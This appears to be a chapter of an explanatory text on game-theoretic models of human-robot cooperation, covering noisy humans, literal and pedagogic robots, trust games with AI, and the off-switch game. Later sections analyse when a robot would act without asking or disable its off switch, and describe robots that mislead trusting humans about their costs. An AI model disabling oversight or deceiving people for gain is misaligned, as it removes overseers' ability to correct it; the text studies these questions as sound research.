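A robot that learns from a noisy human has to assume some value of β, and assuming too high a value can lead it to infer the wrong θ. Suppose a human with θ = 0.8 makes two staples by mistake. A robot that assumes β = 1 expects such a human to do this 16 percent of the time. At β = 5 the figure is 0.2 percent, and at β = 10 it is 0.0006 percent, so the robot almost rules out θ = 0.8 after one mistake. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The paper recommends a lower β as the cautious choice.

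Setting β too low is also a problem, because a robot that assumes β = 0 learns nothing from the human's choices. In the grid simulation described earlier, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that regret was lowest when the robot expected an intermediate amount of noise.

Expecting some noise can help the robot learn from repeated picks in the office. Perfect literal humans with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.49 would both make two staples every day, so the robot could never tell them apart. With β = 5, the first would make two staples 98 percent of the time and the second 37 percent, so a week or two of picks would reveal how strong the preference is. The grid simulation did not test this because it varied only the noise the robot expected, not the teacher's actual noise.

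The assumed β can vary from choice to choice. Systems that learn a reward function from people's comparisons of AI outputs usually use one fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β so that comparisons likely to reflect a cognitive bias count for less.

### When both players expect noise

If both the human and the robot choose noisily, each has to allow for the other's mistakes, and those allowances have to be consistent. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, defined an equilibrium for this case. In an agent quantal response equilibrium, players at every information set are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and they calculate the value of each action from the noisy strategies that everyone follows. In the most common version, the choice probabilities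 follow the Boltzmann rule. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) explains that as the noise vanishes, play approaches a sequential equilibrium, which is closely related to perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Noise gives every pick a positive probability, so Bayes' rule always determines the robot's belief. This eliminates the equilibrium where nobody makes one of each, as the faulty camera did earlier. When β is high, the people most likely to make that pick by accident are those with θ near 0.5, who lose the least by it.

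McKelvey and Palfrey also show that the Boltzmann version selects a single sequential equilibrium in almost every game. The path to it starts at β = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and continues as β gradually rises. In the office-supplies game, the value of the human's own two items tilts their picks slightly toward the item they prefer. The robot's responses follow that tilt and reinforce it, so the path leads to the natural matching rather than the reversed one.

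The tree and the table also no longer give the same predictions. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the human almost always makes two staples. If the robot chose noisily among its 27 response plans, what a plan did after two paperclips would hardly affect the choice, and the robot would often choose a plan with a terrible response there. A robot that waits until it sees two paperclips faces a $54.00 difference between its best and worst batches, and almost never makes the wrong one. McKelvey and Palfrey report that such differences match some experiments in which people played different versions of formally the same game.

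They also compared the theory with data from signaling experiments, and it correctly predicted behavior even in cases that contradicted the intuitive criterion. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing between taking the larger share of a growing pot and letting the game continue. Backward induction predicts that the first player will take the money at once, but people often continue. Researchers had explained this as altruism, but noise can also explain it, because continuing pays off if the other player might fail to take the money.

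In McKelvey and Palfrey's model, all players have the same skill, which seems wrong for a person working with a machine. Rampal and Stragliotto (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium*, let players differ in skill and be uncertain about each other's skill. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) studies a player who chooses exactly against one who chooses noisily, as in the ε example, though the players' interests may conflict.

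### Correlated quantal response

In quantal response equilibrium for simultaneous games, the players' errors are independent. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) proposes an alternative for games played by people and AI systems. It builds on correlated equilibrium, in which an imaginary mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their recommended action, and no player can gain by disobeying. The paper instead allows a limited gain from disobeying each recommendation. Its theory predicts the joint distribution of actions that has maximum entropy within these limits.

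They used twelve two-player games with two actions each, for which Selten and Chmura had published human data in 2008, and collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. The fit measure below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed play, which is zero for a perfect match:

| Players | Cases | Correlated version | Standard version |
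|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 12 | **0.004** | 0.009 |
| AI and AI | 432 | **0.235** | 0.243 |
| Human and AI | 144 | 0.100 | **0.089** |

The correlated version fits human play much better than the standard version and AI play slightly better, but it does worse on the human–AI cases it was partly meant for. Zhao and colleagues created those cases by multiplying the human frequencies by the AI frequencies, without having any human play against an AI. The multiplication makes the two players' choices independent, which favors the standard version.

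Part of the correlated version's advantage elsewhere comes from its flexibility. It has four adjustable limits per game, while the standard version has only one β, and the researchers measured fit on the same data they used to set these parameters. Flexibility isn't the whole explanation, because the correlated version still scored 0.007 on the human games with a single limit for all players and actions. Both versions describe the AI models far less well than they describe people.

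All of these games were simultaneous, so the results don't carry over directly to a robot that moves second. The office robot sees the human's pick before it chooses a batch, so its choice depends on the pick without a mediator.

### Literal or pedagogic

The robot can be wrong about whether the human is trying to teach it, as well as about noise in the human's choices. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse for the robot to expect a teacher when the human isn't teaching, or to fail to expect one when the human is.

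They start with a literal human. The literal robot is the best response to that human. The pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does, and the pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human. Milli and Dragan prove that in any common-payoff game, the four pairings rank as follows:

pedagogic human, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic human, literal robot ≥ literal human, literal robot ≥ literal human, pedagogic robot.

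Each inequality follows from one definition:

- With a pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best response to that human.
- With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one, because that is how Milli and Dragan define a pedagogic human.
- With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is the best response to that human.

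A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The proof requires only that the human do no worse than if they had been literal, so they don't have to teach perfectly.

In the office-supplies game, the two robots are identical, because copying is the best response to both humans.

The literal robot and the pedagogic robot can draw different conclusions from the same behavior. In an example from Milli and Dragan's paper, a robot watches someone walk and has to infer whether stepping on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human walks on the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always chooses the grass. If it isn't, both use the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot assigns a one-in-three probability to the grass being allowed, while the pedagogic robot rules this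 out.

To put numbers on this, suppose the two cases are equally likely beforehand and the robot can then cross the grass or go around. Crossing gains $3 if the grass is allowed and loses $1 if it isn't, and going around is worth nothing. After seeing the pavement, the literal robot crosses, for an expected $0.33, and the pedagogic robot goes around. The averages are:

| Human | Robot | Average payoff |
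|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | $1.50 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | $1.00 |
| Literal | Literal | $1.00 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | $0.75 |

The theorem compares only the two mismatches, so it doesn't show that designers should build literal robots. In this example, the pedagogic robot has the higher average when more than a third of the people it interacts with are teaching. The literal robot is safer only if the designer worries about the worst case or expects few people to teach.

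### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the colored-tile data described earlier, where the three colors allowed eight possible reward functions. The simulated robots initially assigned equal probability to all eight, updated these probabilities after every step, and finally guessed the most probable one. Milli and Dragan measured how often the robots guessed correctly.

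As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching. This contradicts the theoretical ranking, even though Milli and Dragan used a model of teaching that earlier researchers had fitted to human demonstrations.

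One possible reason is that some of the teachers were not teaching, since the literal model described 30 percent of them better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 percent followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot's accuracy was also 90 percent when each simulated person switched between the two models at a rate estimated from a real participant. But at 90 percent, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that these simulations missed.

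Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model that allowed for a mixture of literal and pedagogic behavior did not help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse for inferring what they want. They prove this with a small example. One model assigns the observed behavior four times the probability that another does, but it assigns a lower probability to the true preferences (0.125 compared with 0.148).

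The robot's prior causes the reversal in that example. The data contain twice as many people of one type as of the other, but the robot believes the types are equally common. The less accurate model happens to compensate for this error. With the correct prior, the model that predicts better also infers better. Improving the model of the human may therefore make the robot worse if its prior is still wrong.

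### A reply in favor of pedagogic robots

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal robot can leave people with no way to get what they want. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side, while goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores 1 and each incorrect block scores −1.

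A literal human with goal A always puts a block at the side, while one with goal B does so half the time. If the robot initially gives goal A a probability of b, a block at the side raises this to

2b ÷ (1 + b).

When b is 0.2, the robot's probability for goal A is only 1/3, so it still expects goal B and puts its own block on top. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot is certain that the goal is B and adds one at the side. They build B either way, so a human who wants A cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. Assuming a more rational human does not remove the ceiling, because the literal human with goal B is indifferent between the two moves.

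A pedagogic robot expects people with goal B to start on top, so it takes a block at the side as a sign of goal A and completes the right shape whatever its prior. The human loses nothing by signaling because the order of the blocks doesn't matter for B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when the human can signal every goal distinctly and without loss, a single round of reasoning about each other produces an optimal equilibrium. The office-supplies game does not meet this condition, since three picks cannot distinguish every value of θ and the human with θ = 0.49 has to give up two cents.

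The human's first move signals the goal only because the robot is noisy. When b is 0.2, an exact literal robot builds B after either move, so neither type of human has a reason to prefer one. A slightly noisy robot is more likely to add a second side block after seeing the first. With β = 1 for the robot, a human with goal A expects 0.68 from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top, while a human with goal B expects 1.32 and 1.76, so the two types prefer different moves. As the imagined robot becomes more exact, these differences shrink, and the human must be exponentially more precise to act on them.

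This reply is compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem. If the human is literal and b is 0.2, the pedagogic robot averages 1.2 points and the literal robot 1.6, because people with goal B often start at the side without intending it as a signal. If the human is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot averages 2.0 and the literal robot 1.6. The pedagogic robot therefore does better when more than half of the people are pedagogic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care more about control, since a person who learns how the pedagogic robot interprets their moves can always get the shape they want. They tested this only with simulated humans, so it is unclear how many people would learn this.

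Another approach is to learn how people behave from data. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house the player wanted. The most effective human models combined imitation of real players with a search for good moves. In tests with a simulated player based on imitation alone, the assistant reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 percent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

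## When the robot's payoff differs from the human's

In the office-supplies game, the human and the robot have always received the same payoff. That stops being true if the robot works partly for somebody else. Suppose the company that built the robot also sells staple wire, and has designed it to value the human's total plus 20 cents for every staple the robot makes. Each end point then needs two numbers. For a human with θ = 0.49 who has made two staples, they are:

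| Robot makes | Human's payoff | Robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | $45.12 | $45.12 |
| 50 of each | $51.02 | $61.02 |
| 90 staples | $46.92 | $64.92 |

Backward induction works as before, except that each player now maximizes its own payoff. The robot makes 90 staples, which earns it $3.90 more than the mixed batch would and leaves the human $4.10 worse off. The human can't avoid this, because the robot makes 90 staples whatever the human picks. Any bonus above 10.25 cents per staple has the same effect.

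Backward induction always finds the best end point in the tree when the human and the robot share a payoff. When their payoffs differ, they may disagree about which end point is best, and backward induction can lead to one that is worse for both of them than another.

### The trust game

The standard example is the trust game. The human starts with 10 units and can send any number of them to the robot. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the robot decides how much to return. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), Joyce Berg and colleagues ran the original experiment in 1995 with 60 pairs of students and gave each sender $10.

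If the human sends s and the robot returns r, the human ends with 10 − s + r and the robot with 3s − r. Here are the payoffs for three amounts and two possible responses, with the human's payoff first:

| Human sends | Robot receives | Robot returns nothing | Robot returns half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 5, 15 | 12.5, 7.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 0, 30 | 15, 15 |

A robot that cares only about its own units loses one for every unit it returns, so it returns nothing no matter how much it receives. The human expects this and sends nothing, so the human ends with 10 units and the robot with none, although both could have had 15.

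### Fixing the response plan in advance

Suppose the human knows that the robot will return half of what it receives. If the human sends s units, the human ends with 10 − s + 1.5s = 10 + 0.5s. Each unit sent earns the human an extra half unit, so the human should send all 10, and both players end with 15.

This pair of strategies is not subgame perfect, or even a Nash equilibrium, because a robot holding 30 units could keep them all. It works only if somebody fixes the robot's plan before the human moves, which adds an earlier move to the tree. Economists call the player who makes such a move the Stackelberg leader and the player who responds to it the follower. The human still sends before the robot returns anything, but is now the follower because the robot's plan is already in place.

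The result depends on who the leader is:

- A robot's owner who wanted as many units as possible would have it return 11 units if the human sent all 10, and nothing otherwise. The human would end with 11 and the robot with 19. No plan could earn the robot more than 20, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 30 and the human can always keep 10.
- A human who could program the robot would have it return everything, and would end with 30.
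- A regulator who wanted equal shares would require the robot to return half.

All three plans lead the human to send everything, but the owner's plan leaves the human only one unit better off than if they had kept their money.

The human also has to be able to observe the plan, because otherwise changing it has no effect on what they send. An owner who secretly switched from returning half to returning nothing would get 30 units instead of 15, and a human who expected the switch would send nothing. A hidden choice of plan is therefore the same as the robot's choice of strategy in the original game.

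For a similar reason, the plan must be hard to change. If the owner can update the software after the 10 units have left the human's account, the game tree again includes the robot's original decision. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) discuss a related process they call disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options. Each player must be able to verify that the other has given something up before continuing.

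Sending all 10 can still pay off for a human who thinks the robot might return nothing instead of following the plan. If the robot is supposed to return half, the chance that it will do so has to be above two-thirds. With the owner's plan, the chance has to be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The human has to be more confident that the robot will follow the plan when the plan returns less.

Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, compares the trust game to two cars and a parking spot. The first driver can keep waiting for the spot, which gives the first driver 3 and the second car 0, or move aside. The second car can then pass, for payoffs of 4 and 1, or steal the spot, for 0 and 3. Backward induction predicts that the second car would steal the spot, so the first driver waits. If the second car is a robot that always passes, and the first driver knows this,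 the first driver moves aside and both do better.

The robot's owner could do even better by having it steal slightly less than a quarter of the time. The first driver would expect just over 4 × 0.75 = 3 from moving aside, so they would still move, and the robot would average almost 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 instead of 1. But a driver who saw the robot steal a spot couldn't tell, without many more observations or a way to inspect the program, whether it stole a quarter of the time or half the time.

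### Order matters even when interests nearly coincide

The conflict in the trust game is large because the robot loses every unit it returns. Conitzer and Oesterheld show that a much smaller conflict can also ruin the outcome. In their example, two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two choices. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, and the agent that chose the lower quality also gets a bonus of ε = 4. If the choices are equal, they split the bonus evenly.

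Suppose a human and a robot choose simultaneously in this game. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. But either could choose 6 instead and get 6 + 4 = 10. The other would then do better by choosing 5, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each 2.

If the human chooses first and the robot sees the choice, the robot's best response is to go one lower, unless the human has chosen 0. The human therefore gets 6 from choosing 7, 5 from choosing 6, and so on down to 0 from choosing 1. The human gets 2 from choosing 0, because the robot matches it. So the human chooses 7, the robot chooses 6, and they get 6 and 10 respectively.

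The payoffs are the same in both versions, and only the robot's information differs. In the simultaneous version, the robot's eight decision points form a single information set, so it can't respond to a high choice. Letting it see the choice raises the overall quality from 0 to 6 and leaves both players better off. The robot benefits more, even though the human moves first. It already gets the highest payoff in the game, so its owner would gain nothing by committing to a plan.

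Bringing the players' interests closer together doesn't necessarily help when they choose simultaneously. In a version from Conitzer's slides, quality runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and the bonus is 22. The bonus is now smaller relative to the best quality, but both players still choose 0 and get 11 each. If the human moves first, the human chooses 100 and gets 90, while the robot chooses 90 and gets 112.

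A player who goes one step lower than the other loses one step of quality and gains half the bonus, so whether this pays off depends on how large the bonus is compared with a step. If the bonus in the original game were 1, the player would lose 1 and gain 0.5, so both players could choose 7 in equilibrium.

### Promises that cost nothing

Instead of committing to a plan, the robot could promise to return half. In a single trust game between self-interested players, this promise gives the human no information, because a robot that intended to keep everything would make the same promise.

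Free messages can be informative when the players' interests partly coincide, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how informative. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number t, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and sends a free message about it. The receiver then chooses a number a. The receiver wants a to be as close as possible to t, while the sender wants it to be as close as possible to t + b, so b measures the conflict between them. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between a and that player's target.

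For example, t could be the fraction of a shared robot's day that a human's job really needs, and the human might want a tenth of a day more (b = 0.1). If the robot believed exact reports, the human would add 0.1 to every report. The robot would learn to subtract the 0.1, the human would add more, and exact reports would become useless.

A vaguer message can still work. Suppose the human says only whether t is below or above 0.3. The robot responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A human with t = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. A human with a lower t prefers 0.15 and one with a higher t prefers 0.65, so the human has no reason to lie.

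In this example, the largest number of different messages that an equilibrium can support is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1:

| Conflict b | Most messages | Robot's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15, 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 7 | seven values |

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, so the robot learns least about people who report a high need. When b reaches a quarter, the robot learns nothing. Adding buttons beyond the limit doesn't help here, whereas in the earlier game with free buttons and a shared payoff, more buttons would have let the human describe θ more precisely.

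Free messages can also help players coordinate, as Anwar and Georgalos (2026) show in an experiment in *Playing Against the Machine*. They had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, the players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. After every round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

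Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish defection only about half the time.

This doesn't contradict Crawford and Sobel. In a repeated game, unlike a single trust game, a player who defects can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Lasting cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, and talking helps the players settle on it.

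### How people play trust games with machines

People don't follow backward induction in the trust game. When two humans play, senders typically send about half their money and get back about a third of the tripled amount, which is just enough to break even.

People send somewhat less to AI agents than to humans. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) asked 400 US residents to play one round as the sender, with 10 tokens and either a human or an AI agent as the other player. Participants sent an average of 5.58 tokens to humans and 4.89 to AI agents.

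The gap depended on how the researchers described the other player's goals. Some participants read about a "partner" who wanted what was best for them, and others about an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself:

| Description | Sent to a human | Sent to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, wants what's best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Opponent, wants what's best for itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

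So people did take the other player's payoff into account, but less than the theory predicts, since a selfish receiver would return nothing and so should be sent nothing. They also sent more to players with a skill rating of 10 out of 10 than to those rated 1 out of 10, and the effect of skill did not depend significantly on the player's goals. Yet a skilled opponent is, if anything, more likely to work out that it should keep everything. The stakes were tiny, at a penny per token, and the word "opponent" may by itself have discouraged people from sending tokens. Participants learned nothing about the other player's response plan, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a robot with a binding commitment.

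*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) also found less trust in AI, this time when it acted for another person. The study covered five games and had 3,552 participants. In the trust game, the sender could send either nothing or 2 units, which became 6. When a human would decide how much to return, 74 percent of senders sent the 2 units. When ChatGPT would decide on that person's behalf, 62 percent did. This caution was reasonable, because the version of ChatGPT in the study often sent units as the sender but returned little as the receiver.

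Other language models return more. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants, in which each sender either chose one of two receivers or kept their 10 points. In the first experiment, bots running on GPT-4o returned an average of 19.1 of the 30 points, compared with 11.4 for the human receivers they competed with.

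Senders who didn't know which receivers were bots chose bots and humans about equally often. They expected only 13.7 points from the bots, partly because they attributed humans' stinginess to bots and bots' generosity to humans. In the second experiment, some senders saw labels identifying the bots. At first, these senders chose bots 36 percent of the time and humans 53 percent. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and humans 39 percent.

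This supports the argument about observability. The bots' generosity didn't lead senders to choose them more often until senders could tell that it came from bots. When the game lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, senders learned this even without labels and came to choose bots more often than humans.

The robot can also be the first player, who has to trust the second. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler trust game in which the first player could end the game, for 30 points each, or continue. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The researchers compared 600 new participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States, some of whom played a different game. They set the AI to cooperate as often as human players had.

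| Second players who shared after the first player trusted them | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The difference in Japan was not statistically significant. In the United States, people expected the AI to be cooperative and took advantage of it anyway. Participants there who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

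A first player who continues gets 70 points or nothing, so continuing beats ending the game for 30 points, on average, only if the other player shares more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43 percent. At the rates in the table, a robot that trusted people would average 39 points in Japan but only 24 in the United States, where it should end the game. In this game the human, rather than the robot, would need to commit to a plan, and the robot could not check that plan by inspecting a program.

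### Robots that take advantage of trust

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied the opposite problem. In their model, the robot knows what both players want, while the human has to infer the robot's goals from its actions. A *trusting* human assumes that the robot isn't acting to influence them. Such a human resembles the literal robot, which takes the human's choices at face value, but here the robot is the one being observed, and it may gain by misleading the human.

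In their example, a human and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Both get a point for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying u plates in one round subtracts 0.2u² from the robot's payoff or 0.25u² from the human's, depending on who carries them.

If the human knows the robot's costs, the robot carries two plates in each round. Its payoff is 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the human gets 4. If the human instead trusts the robot to show its costs honestly, the robot does better by carrying one plate in the first round and none in the second. A second plate in the same round adds one point, but its cost is three times that of the first, so an honest robot would leave it behind only if its cost factor were above 1/3. The human therefore concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and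 carries two in the second round. The robot gets 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the human gets 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

A human who knows that the robot might be misleading them can still be fooled. If they were confident that the robot's costs were low, seeing it bring one plate wouldn't change their mind, and the robot would carry all four. But if they thought that any cost factor from 0 to 1.5 was equally likely, the trick would work even on a perfectly rational human, because robots with truly high costs would also bring one plate.

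A robot can sometimes benefit the human by influencing them. In a simulation where a human and a robot pushed a table toward a goal, the robot first pulled it the wrong way to convince the human to take over. Both got better payoffs than they did when the robot didn't try to influence the human.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. The robot's goals included getting the person more involved, which can be useful in rehabilitation, where robots often assist too much. When the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start, people did more of the work, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. People also misread the robot's intentions. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright averaged 3.45, compared with 5.60 for a robot that simply helped.

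## Adding a further move for the human

In the office-supplies game, the robot moves last. Suppose it could also give the human another move. After the human's first choice, the robot picks a possible action, then takes it, does nothing, or proposes it to the human, who approves or stops it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the last two moves of such a tree to find out when a robot would let a human switch it off. Acting without asking stands for disabling the off switch, and handing the decision back stands for leaving the switch within the human's reach. The action is worth U to the human, and doing nothing is worth 0. Both players receive the same payoff. Only the human knows U, but the robot has a belief about it, which it could have formed by watching the human's first choice.

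### What handing back is worth

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

```
CHANCE
 |
 +-- U = +10 (0.6) -- ROBOT
 |                     +-- acts                      +10
 |                     +-- does nothing                0
 |                     +-- hands back -- HUMAN
 |                                        +-- approves   +10
 |                                        +-- stops        0
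 |
 +-- U = -20 (0.4) -- ROBOT
                       +-- acts                      -20
                       +-- does nothing                0
                       +-- hands back -- HUMAN

+-- approves   -20

+-- stops        0
```

The robot's two points form one information set, but each of the human's points is a subgame, so we can solve those first. A rational human approves the action when U is +10 and stops it when U is −20. The robot's options are therefore worth:

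- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Doing nothing: 0.
- Handing back: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The same reasoning works for any belief about U. A rational human chooses the larger of U and 0, so handing the decision back is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This maximum is always at least U and at least 0, so its expected value can't be lower than that of acting or of doing nothing. It is higher than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

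Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons a robot might still not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences.

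The result also depends on treating the human as a second chooser. If the robot instead models the human as a chance move that approves with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, handing back is worth p times the expected value of acting. This is never more than the value of the better option between acting and doing nothing. In the example, if the human decides by flipping a coin, handing back is worth −1.

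### A veto in the office-supplies game

In the office example, the robot could make the mixed batch instead of nothing when the human declines its proposal. Suppose a literal human makes two staples and the robot proposes 90 more, with 50 of each as the mixed batch. The proposal is then worth 90(1−θ) − 50 = 40 − 90θ more than the mixed batch, so the human should approve it when θ is below 4/9.

The robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. If it makes 90 staples without asking, the batch is worth $67.50 on average. If it asks, the average is $67.78, the same as for a robot that knows θ. Asking in the same way after two paperclips raises the average total to $69.28, a cent more than the pedagogic human got without a veto.

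The human with θ = 0.49 can now make two staples, decline the 90 staples and end up with $51.02. They no longer have to give up two cents to keep the robot from making too many staples. The veto also makes the pair depend less on the human's skill as a teacher, but only if the human uses it correctly.

### When the human might choose wrongly

Return to the example with +10 and −20, and suppose the human makes the wrong final choice with probability e. Handing back is then worth

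0.6 × (1−e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This reaches zero at e = 3/7, or about 43 percent. Above that rate, the robot should do nothing, which in effect means switching itself off rather than resisting being switched off.

Resistance becomes a problem when the robot expects the action to be good. If U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting is worth 7 and handing back is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot should act without asking if the human's error rate e is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. In the office example, where making 90 staples is usually the right response to the human making two, the limit is only 1/65, or about 1.5 percent. A correct veto saves the human at most $5, while a mistaken one can cost them up to $40.

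Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They argue that the car should not offer the child an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with the driving. If the robot is certain about U, any chance of human error makes handing the decision back to the human worse than the robot's own best option.

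The human's errors do less damage if they are rarer when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.1, the human in the original example errs about 21 percent of the time, and handing back is worth 3.43. If the human erred at that same rate whatever the stakes, handing back would be worth 3.07. The number of robots can also matter. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes cases with two robots where one asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less rational.

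A designer could make the robot always hand the decision back to the human by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but too much uncertainty makes its proposals worse when it has several actions to choose from. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty lowered the average payoff more when the robot had more possible actions.

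Their model also assumes that the robot can get further information only from the human. Suppose the robot in the original example could disable the switch, run a test that revealed U, and then decide. That would be worth 6, while handing the decision back to a human who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 4.6. The robot would then have a reason to disable the switch even though it is uncertain about U.

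### Human errors as chance moves

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that a human who makes mistakes is not a rational player in the usual sense of game theory. They moved the mistakes into the tree. One chance move sets U, and a second determines whether the human is rational or "anti-rational," meaning that they make the worse choice. The robot sees neither. With e = 0.1, the original example has four cases:

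| U | Human | Probability | Human's response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | Rational | 0.54 | Approves | +10 |
| +10 | Anti-rational | 0.06 | Stops | 0 |
| −20 | Rational | 0.36 | Stops | 0 |
| −20 | Anti-rational | 0.04 | Approves | −20 |

Handing back is worth 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.6, as before. Wängberg and colleagues call the four cases subgames, but they are not subgames in the strict sense because the robot can't tell them apart.

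Their version works for any belief about U and any pattern of errors. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human is rational in each of those two cases. If the human wrongly stops good actions at rate g and wrongly approves bad ones at rate b, handing the choice back in the example is worth 6(1−g) − 8b. A human who approves everything has g = 0 and b = 1, which gives −2, the same as acting without asking.

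The formula in the paper's main theorem has an error. It multiplies the losses by the probability that the human is rational, when it should use the probability that they are anti-rational, as the proof does. The error carries over to a corollary, which as printed implies that the robot would never prefer acting to handing back.

To fit the mistakes into standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat an anti-rational human as a rational player who wants to minimize the original utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes are not trying to harm themselves. The calculation is still correct when there are only two options, because the option that isn't best must be the worst. With three options, a mistake isn't necessarily the worst choice. A human who wants paperclips might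 mistakenly make one paperclip and one staple, which is not as bad as making two staples.

### A message before the robot moves

Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot in this version never learns the human's preferences. They put the human's first move back into the game as a message. In their example, the human wants to make a good risotto and the robot can suggest a new recipe. Play goes as follows:

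1. Chance draws the human's taste and the errors in their judgment.
2. The human sends a list of comparisons between recipes, such as preferring one amount of butter to another.
3. The robot updates its belief about the human's taste. It then uses its new recipe, keeps the human's old one, or defers.
4. If the robot defers, the human approves the new recipe or switches the robot off and keeps the old one.

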